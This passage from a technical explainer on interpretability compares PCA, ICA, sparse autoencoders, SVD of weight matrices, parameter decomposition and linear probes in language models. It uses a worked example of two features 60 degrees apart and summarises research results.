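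The first component is (0.866, 0.5), which lies exactly halfway between the two features, 30 degrees from each. The second is (0.5, −0.866), which is w₁ − w₂. Their scores are

0.866(f₁ + f₂) and 0.5(f₁ − f₂).

So PCA returns the sum and the difference of the features, and each score has a squared correlation of 0.5 with each feature. A researcher who looked up the inputs with the highest scores on the first component would find examples of both features, and might label the component with whatever those examples have in common. The first component accounts for 75% of the variance, but its score alone doesn't show whether an input has only the first feature or only the second.

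Unequal variances make PCA more accurate for one feature and less accurate for the other. If f₁ has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the first component moves to within 7 degrees of w₁. The second component must stay perpendicular to the first, which puts it 37 degrees away from w₂.

PCA can fail to find even orthogonal features if their variances are equal. If w₂ were (0, 1), the covariance matrix would be the identity, with both eigenvalues equal to 1. Every direction would have the same variance, so any pair of perpendicular axes would be a valid answer, and the result would depend on random variation in the sample. A correlation of just 0.01 between the two values would make the components the sum and difference of the features, as in the 60-degree case. PCA reliably finds orthogonal features only if they are nearly uncorrelated and have clearly different variances.

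PCA also returns at most d components, even when a layer stores more than d features. For example, three features at 120 degrees in a plane, with independent values of variance 1, give a covariance matrix with both eigenvalues equal to 1.5, so PCA returns two arbitrary axes for three features. The same can happen in a large layer. Total squared overlap between features is smallest when their Gram matrix has d equal nonzero eigenvalues. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the covariance matrix has the same eigenvalues up to a common factor. The activations of a layer that stored such features with the least total overlap would therefore vary equally in every direction, and PCA would find no structure.

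### Why covariance cannot identify the features

No analysis of the covariance matrix alone can identify the features, because different sets of features can produce the same matrix. The 60-degree pair has the same covariance as two orthogonal features, one along the pair's bisector with variance 1.5 and one along their difference with variance 0.5.

In general, let the columns of a matrix A be the feature directions, each scaled by the standard deviation of its feature. If the feature values are uncorrelated, the covariance is C = AAᵀ. Replacing A with AQ, where Q is any rotation, changes the directions but not the covariance, since AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) factors a square A into a rotation, a stretch and a second rotation, and shows that the covariance determines only two of the three. In 2,304 dimensions, the undetermined rotation has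 about 2.7 million free angles.

Sparse features also shape the data in ways that covariance doesn't capture. Suppose each feature in the 60-degree example is zero on 95% of inputs and positive or negative on the rest. Most inputs with any active feature have only one, so their activations lie on one of two lines, along w₁ and w₂. A scatter plot would show an X whose arms cross at 60 degrees, while the orthogonal pair with the same covariance would give an X with perpendicular arms. The two plots are easy to tell apart, but PCA gives the same result for both because it uses only the variances and covariances.

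The features are identifiable here because their values are sparse. If the values were normally distributed, both plots would show the same elliptical cloud, and no method could recover the original directions from it.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this extra information. It starts with PCA and then rescales each component's score to have variance 1, a step called whitening. In the 60-degree example, the whitened scores are

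0.707(f₁ + f₂) and 0.707(f₁ − f₂).

In these new coordinates, the first feature has direction (0.707, 0.707) and the second (0.707, −0.707), so whitening has turned the 60-degree angle between them into a right angle. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as only half of ICA. The other half is finding a rotation, which here is 45 degrees.

ICA uses the rotation that makes the scores as far from normally distributed as possible. Mixtures of independent values tend to be closer to a normal distribution than the values themselves. For instance, if two features each have a kurtosis of 20, an equal mixture of them has a kurtosis of 11.5, closer to the normal distribution's 3. Rotating until the kurtosis is highest therefore separates the two features. Undoing the whitening then restores the angle of 60 degrees between their directions, though the order and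 signs of the features remain arbitrary.

At most one feature can be normally distributed. *Signals as Parametric Curves* (2018) explains that if all the features are, the whitened data look the same under every rotation.

ICA falls between PCA and a sparse autoencoder. Its directions don't have to be orthogonal in the original space, but it can still have at most d of them. Like PCA, it requires uncorrelated scores. This suits features that are independent, but "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so two ICA components can't both match their values exactly.

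*A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) compares PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) on images of faces. Each principal component seemed to mix the person's identity, the style of glasses and the lighting, while ICA gave more interpretable components. ICA has received much less attention than sparse autoencoders in work on language models, partly because standard implementations of ICA often fail on language model activations.

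### The first component in language models

The direction of greatest variance in a language model's activations often has little to do with the content of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

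The first component can dominate because a few activation entries take enormous values at certain token positions, mostly regardless of the input. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, positions that attract attention from the rest of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position, and excluding that position lowers the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7% even without the first position. PCA results can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher includes the first token.

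This direction matters to the network, so variance is not entirely misleading here. But explained variance can make a reconstruction look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. A high percentage of variance explained by a few principal components is equally uninformative if most of it comes from this direction.

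### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

In 2023, the evidence favoured sparse autoencoders over PCA and ICA. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested 150 directions per method in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. GPT-4 described the text that activated each direction, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the direction's activations on other text. Each direction's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

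The sparse autoencoders' latents, units that each have their own direction, scored higher on average than principal components, independent components, random directions or single neurons. Independent components were the best alternative and did about as well as the autoencoders in layer 4. In the final layer, the autoencoders had almost no advantage.

A direction's interpretability score had almost no correlation with the variance of its activations (0.02). The score had weak positive correlations (0.15 to 0.24) with the activations' skew and kurtosis, which are high when a direction is usually inactive and occasionally very active. This is some evidence against using variance to rank directions by how meaningful they are.

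More recently, Liu and Han (2026) argued in *ICA Lens* that earlier researchers underestimated ICA because they used off-the-shelf implementations. Liu and Han scaled every activation to length one before fitting and accepted a fit once 95% of its components had converged. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, this produced usable results in 10 of the 12 layers, compared with 2 for the standard procedure.

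They then drew 150 components at random from three models, tried to label them by hand, and gave 127 of them high-confidence labels, such as "After" and "Gaming language". A second expert tested these labels on new prompts and found full support for 121 and partial support for 6. The exercise didn't include principal components or SAE latents, so it shows only that ICA components are often interpretable.

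Liu and Han compared PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders directly using sparse probing, which tests how well a few directions capture a labelled property such as the topic of a news article. The researcher picks the k directions whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the property, then trains a classifier on only those k activations. ICA was competitive with publicly available sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. In a related test, Liu and Han deleted the directions most relevant to one class and measured the effect on classifiers for all classes. ICA gave more selective edits than the autoencoders when few directions were deleted, but the autoencoders caught up and could do better when many were deleted.

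PCA and ICA have the same limit of d components, so PCA's lower scores in sparse probing can't be due to that limit alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders with fewer latents than dimensions were still more interpretable than the alternatives. But unlike PCA, ICA allows oblique directions and looks for non-Gaussian distributions instead of high variance, and these comparisons don't separate the effects of those two differences.

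Outside language models, *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) compared the methods on vectors that represent online shoppers and film viewers. ICA was again the closest competitor to the sparse autoencoder, which had four times as many latents as the vectors had dimensions.

Good scores on these tests don't guarantee that a method has found the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. In sparse probing with five latents, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. A tie between ICA and sparse autoencoders on this test is therefore weak evidence that they found the same features.

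ICA and SAEs appear to find directions that overlap only partly. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE latent with the most similar direction. Among the components they sampled from GPT-2 Small, the median cosine similarity was 0.44, with a range from 0.10 to 0.75. The nearest of 30,000 random directions in that model's 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so the typical match is far better than chance but far from exact. When the match was poor, the SAE latent was usually inactive on the text that most strongly activated the ICA component.

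Reconstruction error is harder to compare because principal component scores are almost never exactly zero. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a PCA baseline that treats every component as a latent. This baseline reconstructs the activations perfectly but uses about as many active components per input as the model has dimensions.

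A fairer comparison limits both methods to the same number of active directions. With 64 each, Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders explained more of the variance outside the first component than PCA did, although they left 12–33% of it unexplained. This is consistent with PCA's guarantee, which covers only methods that use the same k directions for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder can use a different 64 for each.

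PCA can also choose directions separately for each input, by keeping the k components with the largest scores on that input instead of the first k components. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on vectors that two models produce to describe each pixel of the Earth's surface. With k = 16, this method closed 67% of the reconstruction gap between ordinary PCA and a sparse autoencoder for one model and 50% for the other. So at least half of the autoencoder's advantage in reconstruction came from choosing directions separately for each input, which doesn't require non-orthogonal directions.

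### Where PCA works well

PCA works well when one direction has far more variance than the others, because the data then determine that direction precisely. The massive activations described by Delisle and Tan are an example. When they trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of latents. As a result, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in another run. Removing the first principal component before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of these latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

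A dominant direction can also correspond to a property people recognise. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) applied PCA to neural network representations of galaxy images. The first component separated smooth galaxies from those with a disk or other visible features, with a correlation of up to about 0.87. Components beyond the first 64 had almost no correlation with any of the labelled properties, and SAE latents matched those properties better overall.

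PCA also works well for finding a low-dimensional structure when the individual axes don't matter. Prieto and colleagues selected only the twelve directions for the months in their word model and used PCA to display the circle they form. A perfectly regular circle has the same variance along every axis in its plane, so PCA can't single out two meaningful axes, but it does find the plane, which is enough to show the circle.

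Researchers can also choose the data so that the feature they want to find dominates the variance. One way is to use contrast pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in one property, such as a true and a false statement about the same subject. Researchers run the model on both versions, subtract one version's activations from the other's, which removes anything the two share, and apply PCA to the differences.

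In the 60-degree example, suppose f₁ differs by +2 or −2 within each pair, equally often, while f₂ differs only by small independent amounts with a variance of 0.1. The first component of the differences is then less than one degree from w₁, even though w₁ overlaps with w₂. The order within the pairs has to vary, because if f₁ always differed by +2, subtracting the mean in the first step of PCA would remove the direction the researcher wanted to find.

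The method depends on well-matched pairs. If the false statements also tend to contain rarer words, the first component will mix falsehood with word rarity, even if the two features have orthogonal directions.

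## Singular value decomposition of weight matrices

The results of principal component analysis depend on which text a researcher runs through the model. Singular value decomposition (SVD) applies the same mathematics to the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, so it needs no text. But in SVD, the directions a matrix responds to must be orthogonal to one another, and so must the directions it outputs.

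### Reading a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. SVD writes any such matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the input with an input direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a gain σᵢ, and scales an output direction uᵢ by the result. The directions, called singular vectors, have length one. The gains, called singular values, are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The matrix stretches the first input direction most, and each later input direction is the one it stretches most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

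In a transformer, each attention head has two matrices suited to singular value decomposition. The query–key matrix determines how strongly one token attends to another, and the value–output matrix determines what the head copies into the residual stream. Each MLP layer (a block of neurons between attention layers) also has a matrix leading into its neurons and another leading out.

Researchers usually label a singular vector by projecting it onto the vocabulary, which means multiplying it by the model's output layer. This layer normally turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for each token. If the highest-scoring tokens were "red", "scarlet" and "crimson", the label would be "red". The lowest-scoring tokens are just as informative, because reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the product uᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged. The projection only works for vectors in the residual stream, so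 it can't label those on the neuron side of an MLP matrix.

Interpreting an output direction through a list of tokens assumes that later layers don't change the direction's effect much. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, using a variant of SVD. It added each output direction to the residual stream and compared the resulting logit changes with the direction's token scores. For MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was about 0.91 in the last layer but between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six. A list of tokens can therefore be a poor guide to what a direction in an early layer does.

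### Two operations at 60 degrees

Suppose a matrix performs two operations. It maps the input (1, 0) to the output w₁ = (1, 0), and the input (0, 1) to w₂ = (0.5, 0.866). The inputs are orthogonal, but the outputs are 60 degrees apart. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the table of dot products between the two outputs. Its rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the following decomposition:

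| Gain | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.866, 0.5) |
| 0.71 | (0.707, −0.707) | (0.5, −0.866) |

The first piece responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference, so neither is one of the original operations. The SVD mixes the input directions even though the original inputs were orthogonal. The output directions are the same as the principal components of the 60-degree features, because independent inputs of equal variance would produce those activations.

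Deleting a piece therefore affects both operations. Without the first piece, the input (1, 0) produces (0.25, −0.433) and the input (0, 1) produces (−0.25, 0.433). Without the second, both inputs produce (0.75, 0.433), so later layers can't distinguish the two inputs. SVD is guaranteed to recover the original operations only if their inputs are orthogonal, their outputs are orthogonal and their gains differ.

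SVD can still find one operation that is much stronger than the rest. If the first operation is five times as strong, so that (1, 0) maps to (5, 0), the top output direction is within about 1 degree of w₁ and the top input direction is within 6 degrees of (1, 0). The second output direction is still 31 degrees from w₂. A clean top singular vector is therefore evidence that a head performs one dominant operation, whether or not its operations are orthogonal.

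Near-equal singular values make individual singular vectors unstable, just as near-equal variances do for principal components. For example, if a 2×2 diagonal matrix has singular values of 1.01 and 1, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries rotates its singular vectors by 32 degrees. With singular values of 2 and 1, the same change rotates them by less than 1 degree. Singular vectors with near-equal singular values can still span a well-determined space.

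### Token lists and concept labels

Manvi and Tajreen credit Beren Millidge and Sid Black with showing in 2022 that singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices often give interpretable groups of tokens, and that researchers can edit these vectors. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) applied SVD to image networks. Brown, who worked on that project, reported that the top direction was consistently less interpretable than the others. In VGG-16, an image classifier, it tended to represent a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

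More recently, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposed the output layers of three language models. These matrices have one row per token, so each singular vector on the token side is a list of token scores. For each of the top 30 vectors, Miyashita calculated the average cosine similarity between the rows of the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The averages over the 30 vectors were 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.39 for Gemma-2-2B.

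Some groups were easy to recognise. One in GPT-OSS-120B contained software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and the most coherent group in Gemma-2-2B, with a score of 0.88, contained English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling. But the tokens in each group were selected for their high scores on the same singular vector, so they share a component along it, which tends to raise their cosines. Another vector in GPT-OSS-120B combined "auditor" with "Avatar" and "vamp". Miyashita suggests that these share a theme of authority and its subversion, but SVD could also have mixed unrelated directions.

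Near-equal singular values may explain another of Miyashita's results. Before instruction tuning, the top tokens for several singular vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B were brackets and punctuation. Afterwards, they were words from several languages. Gemma's vectors hardly changed. Miyashita concludes that Qwen's tuning reassigned these directions to new vocabulary. However, the second to twentieth singular values of the tuned Qwen model fall only from 22.9 to 14.3, so neighbouring values differ by less than 3% on average. When values are this close, a small change to the weights could rotate the vectors and produce very different token lists. Comparing the spaces that groups of vectors span would be a better test.

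*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applied SVD to CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. The study decomposed the value–output matrices of all 16 heads in each of the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 model, giving 64 singular vectors per head and 4,096 in total. It described each vector as a weighted sum of a few text concepts. With five concepts per vector, one description included "pink red" and "red telephone", and another included "late december" and "winterwear".

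Their procedure chooses concepts that fit the vector but also favours concepts similar to those already chosen, so part of the coherence comes from the procedure itself. Stronger evidence comes from editing, where they changed the gains of selected singular vectors without retraining. This reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues and improved its performance on some classification tasks. But an edit can help even if the direction also contains other features, as long as those features matter little to the task.

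### Tests on attention heads

Interpretable labels don't establish that singular vectors match the features a head uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested whether they match in a network whose features were known. They added an attention head to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and trained it to attend from one token to another when the first contained one feature of a particular pair and the second contained the other. They also trained the network to reconstruct its inputs.

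Without the attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten antipodal pairs. When the head had to respond to one pair of features, its query–key matrix developed a single large singular value, with singular vectors along those two features. The two features also became orthogonal to all the others. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors and became nearly orthogonal, which left about ten dimensions for the other 60.

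Training can therefore make the assumption behind SVD true for the features that one head uses, even when the layer has more features than dimensions. During training, the singular vectors tended to move towards the features first, and the features then shifted to match them. Franco and colleagues prove parts of this account separately. If the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, a head trained on one pair of features has top singular vectors exactly along that pair. If the head is fixed and the loss penalizes overlap, the best arrangement of features is orthogonal.

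These results cover one head that detects no more pairs than it has dimensions. With more pairs, some features began to share singular vectors. The toy features were also statistically independent, but Prieto and colleagues found that correlated words often share directions.

The features of a real model aren't known in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction instead. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature matches a singular vector, only a few pieces of the query–key matrix should contribute to that attention. They gave Pythia-160M, a small language model, a prompt from the indirect object identification task, in which a model has to work out who receives something, for example by completing "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna".

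In the heads known to matter for this task, between one and four singular vectors usually accounted for the attention. The contributions became concentrated in fewer vectors during training. This didn't happen when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the gains, so the singular axes concentrate the contributions better than arbitrary ones do. Most of the GPT-2 heads they examined also needed only a few vectors.

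A small count does not imply that each vector is a feature. In the 60-degree example, an input that triggers only one operation has an equal component along both input directions, so a count of two could mean either two features or one feature split between two singular vectors.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined how singular vectors affect a model's predictions. They decomposed the query–key, value–output and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and gave each piece a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while using as few pieces as possible.

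Removing 91% of the pieces lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70 on the indirect object task. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", removing 97% lowered accuracy from 0.77 to 0.75. On a third task, which required the model to continue a text with a larger number, the exact-match score was only 0.33 with 95% removed. The selected pieces preserved the model's predictions much better than those with the largest gains did.

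To "remove" a piece from a value–output or MLP matrix, Ahmad and colleagues fed it activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, rather than setting its output to zero. Their result shows that a few pieces account for most of the difference between the two prompts, but the others may still be necessary for both.

Within one head, Ahmad and colleagues found a piece that separated names from actions. Its average activation was 3.5 on names such as "Mary" and −4.4 on words such as "went". The head's top piece mainly detected the first token of the text, as did the top pieces of some other heads. The researchers acknowledge that they only adjusted the weights of fixed singular vectors, so they couldn't have found a better direction between two of those vectors.

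### What the weights leave out

A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches inputs along a given direction, but not how much real inputs vary along it. Suppose two pieces of the matrix have singular values of 5 and 1, and inputs along their directions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. The outputs then have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, so the piece with the smaller singular value has four times the effect. Gentile and colleagues note that an output direction's contribution also depends on the attention scores. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to attention often came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values.

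Researchers can correct for this by rescaling the matrix to reflect the covariance of its inputs before applying SVD. But the method then needs data, and its output directions become the principal components of the matrix's outputs, so it has all the limits of PCA.

Manvi and Tajreen measured how well singular vectors describe the outputs of Gemma-2-2B's matrices on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. They scored each direction by the average share of the output's squared length along it, minus the share along a random direction. In the attention output matrix of layer 6, the top singular vectors scored 0.097 on average. When they divided the matrix into blocks of columns and applied SVD to each block, the average rose to 0.346. They conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly.

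However, orthogonality limits the singular vectors' average score. The default settings give eight directions for this matrix. The shares of the output along eight orthogonal directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.125. An average of 0.097 means that the eight singular vectors together capture about 78% of the output. Directions from different blocks don't have to be orthogonal, and they can average 0.346 only if several of them overlap, so that the same part of the output is counted more than once. The comparison is therefore better evidence that different blocks produce overlapping outputs than that the singular vectors miss most of what the matrix does.

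MLP layers are harder to analyse because a nonlinear function separates their two matrices. If two pieces of the first matrix contribute 1 and −1 to a neuron with a ReLU, the neuron outputs 0. Alone, the first piece would produce 1 and the second 0, so their separate outputs don't sum to the combined output. SVD also ignores the neuron axes. A two-by-two identity matrix and a 45-degree rotation both have two singular values of 1, but they compute different functions when a ReLU follows.

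In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML, 2026), Xue and Andrzejak applied SVD to MLP matrices across the GPT-2 family. They treat each input direction as a detector and its output direction as the effect, and they measure how much each pair contributes to the model's predictions. Their method is orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train an additional network. Every matrix has an orthogonal decomposition like this, though, so evidence about the features has to come from the measured contributions rather than from the decomposition's existence.

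Manvi and Tajreen had to account for the nonlinearity explicitly. In Gemma-2-2B, one matrix computes a gate that multiplies the value each neuron receives from another matrix. Directions taken from that second matrix alone failed their tests. Directions taken after adjusting the matrix for the gates' average values passed, but those averages had to be measured on text, so this part of the method was no longer data-free.

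### Splitting weights without right angles

The matrix in the 60-degree example is also exactly the sum of its two original operations:

W = w₁(1, 0) + w₂(0, 1),

where (1, 0) and (0, 1) are row vectors. Each term is a rank-one matrix, with one input direction and one output direction, just like a piece of the SVD. But once the pieces don't have to be orthogonal, there are infinitely many ways to split W into two of them, so choosing one requires another criterion.

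Parameter decomposition chooses pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible. The input (1, 0) needs one piece under the split into original operations, but both pieces under the SVD. If most inputs trigger only one operation, this criterion favours the original operations. Like ICA, parameter decomposition therefore relies on how the data are distributed.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attribution-based version. It represents the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can span several layers. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components affect the output most, then trains those components to reproduce the output on their own. A penalty on singular values encourages each component to have low rank. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the method recovered one component per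 feature even though the features overlapped. It also recovered the individual functions in networks that computed more nonlinear functions than they had neurons.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation this approach requires. According to Shi and colleagues, the method uses rank-one pieces and replaces the gradient estimates with learned random masks, which also makes it less sensitive to its settings.

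In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed an entire four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each token. They required that removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, not change the model's output. To enforce this, they tested random combinations and combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

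To handle superposition, Bushnaq and colleagues let the method use more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. They provided 38,912 pieces for 24 matrices, while SVD would give at most 18,432. Only about 10,000 stayed in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. In a separate test, they varied the number available from half to four times the original, and the number that activated at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In this model, the freedom to choose the angles between pieces therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra pieces.

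Many of the rank-one pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to newlines. Most of those in the query and key matrices were spread across several attention heads, so a separate SVD of each head could not have found them. Some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the piece's input direction or against it.

The reconstruction's prediction loss was 2.72 with all the pieces, close to the original model's 2.71, but rose to 2.94 when it kept only the pieces with nonzero predicted importance for each token. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute. Some combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces were also unsafe to remove. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions, and a 160-step search produced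 25. Setting all the weight matrices to zero produced 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard complete robustness to such searches as necessarily desirable, but these results are far from the ideal in which every combination can be removed safely.

Shi and colleagues also report a more basic objection from Chris Olah and co-workers, who question whether a network's mechanisms combine linearly in its weights. If they don't, no sum of weight components will separate the mechanisms cleanly, whether or not the components are orthogonal.

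## Linear probes, concept removal and subspace search

Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition work without labels. A researcher who already has a property in mind, such as whether a statement is true, can instead collect labelled examples and look for a direction that predicts the label, usually with a linear probe. Probes don't constrain the angles between directions, but they find readout directions, which researchers often treat as feature directions. The two differ when features overlap, and the difference matters most for methods that delete a feature or swap it between inputs.

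### Reading a feature that overlaps with another

A linear probe scores an activation h as v·h + b, where v is a weight vector and b is a constant. Researchers fit v and b on activations with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. For a yes-or-no property, they usually use logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and finds the v and b that make the correct labels most probable.

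In the 60-degree example, the plain dot product with w₁ gave 2.5 when the first feature's value was 2. The exact readout direction is

v₁ = (1, −0.577).

If two features have directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart, an activation with 2 units of the first and 1 of the second is (2.5, 0.866). The exact readout for the first feature is v₁ = (1, −0.577), whose dot product with the activation is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. This readout ignores the second feature because it is orthogonal to w₂, which puts it 30 degrees away from w₁. The exact readout for the second feature is v₂ = (0, 1.155), which gives 1. The two readouts are therefore 120 degrees apart, twice the angle between the features.

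In general, let the columns of a matrix W be the feature directions, so that h = Wf. If these directions are linearly independent, the rows of the pseudoinverse

W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

are exact readouts, since W⁺h = W⁺Wf = f. The formula takes the plain dot products Wᵀh and then uses the inverse of the Gram matrix to undo the mixing. Each readout is orthogonal to every feature direction except its own. It is parallel to its own only if that feature is orthogonal to all the others.

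When there are more features than dimensions, linear probes can't recover every feature exactly, but a nonlinear decoder may still recover features that a linear probe reads poorly.

Cancelling the overlap also amplifies noise. If the activation contains noise of equal variance in every direction, reading with v₁ gives 1.33 times the noise variance of reading with w₁. For two features 10 degrees apart, the factor would be 33. The best readout for noisy data therefore lies somewhere between w₁ and v₁.

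### From the readout back to the feature direction

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the readout a filter and the feature direction a pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which gives both sensors weights of equal size even though the second records none of the brain signal.

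In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. Its weight vector is 63 degrees from the line between the class averages. The weight on the second channel cancels noise that the channels share, which raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter to its pattern. For a single readout v, the pattern is

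a = Σv / (vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation entry and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. If the two feature values in the 60-degree example are independent with variance 1, Σv₁ is exactly (1, 0), so the formula recovers w₁.

This conversion works for one probe at a time only if the feature values are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the formula gives w₁ + 0.5w₂, which is 19 degrees from w₁. A version that takes several readouts together would recover both directions, but it would require correct readouts for both features.

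The cosine between two probes can also mislead. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.5, although the cosine between the features is 0.5 and the two scores are uncorrelated. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares truthfulness probes using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations, which equals the correlation between the probes' scores. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied in fewer than 100, so much of the ordinary cosine depended on directions that hardly affected any score.

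### Classifiers and differences of means

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. Suppose the first feature in the 60-degree example is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second has the same average in both groups. The difference of means is then 2w₁, which is parallel to the feature direction despite the overlap. With enough data and little noise, a good linear classifier approaches v₁ instead, because projecting onto v₁ removes the variation due to the second feature.

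The difference of means is therefore better for steering (adding a vector to the activation to change the model's output). Adding w₁ raises only the first feature, whereas adding v₁ = 1.33w₁ − 0.67w₂ raises the first by 1.33 and lowers the second by 0.67.

A single formula connects the two:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference of means and I is the identity matrix. In the example, λ = 0 gives the direction of v₁, a very large λ gives that of w₁, and λ = 1 gives one 14 degrees from w₁. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a family of this kind to compare directions for detection and steering. It cautions that trained logistic probes may not belong to the family. With fewer examples than dimensions, a weakly regularized probe tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, called the maximum-margin direction.

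The difference of means points in the wrong direction when the label is correlated with another feature. If the second feature averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, the difference becomes 2w₁ + w₂, which is again 19 degrees off. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that contrast pairs reduce this problem.

Probes can also rely on the wrong feature when features are correlated, even if the feature directions are orthogonal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin probe can give weight to a feature correlated with the concept even when the concept's own feature is enough to classify every example correctly.

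For example, suppose the concept lies along (1, 0) and another feature lies along (0, 1). Most positive examples are at (1, 1), a few are at (3, −1), and the negative examples are at the opposite points. A probe along (1, 0) makes no errors, and the nearest examples are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe along (0.707, 0.707) also makes no errors, but increases that distance to 1.41. This is the maximum-margin probe, and it points 45 degrees away from the concept's direction.

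In practice, the two methods often classify about equally well. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found this for true and false statements, including on kinds of data the probes were not trained on. But the difference of means had more influence on the model's outputs, as expected if truth overlaps with other features. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, the paper also uses the covariance to correct for overlap before classifying.

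The two directions can also be very similar. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that their average cosine for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80, where 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees. High cosines don't establish that the other features are orthogonal, since noise or strong regularization also moves a classifier towards the difference of means.

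A direction that resembles a probe may have little effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) selected the 16 SAE latents whose directions aligned best with a probe and found that intervening on them changed the model's behaviour only weakly. Intervening on 16 latents selected for both their alignment and how active they were had a substantially larger effect.

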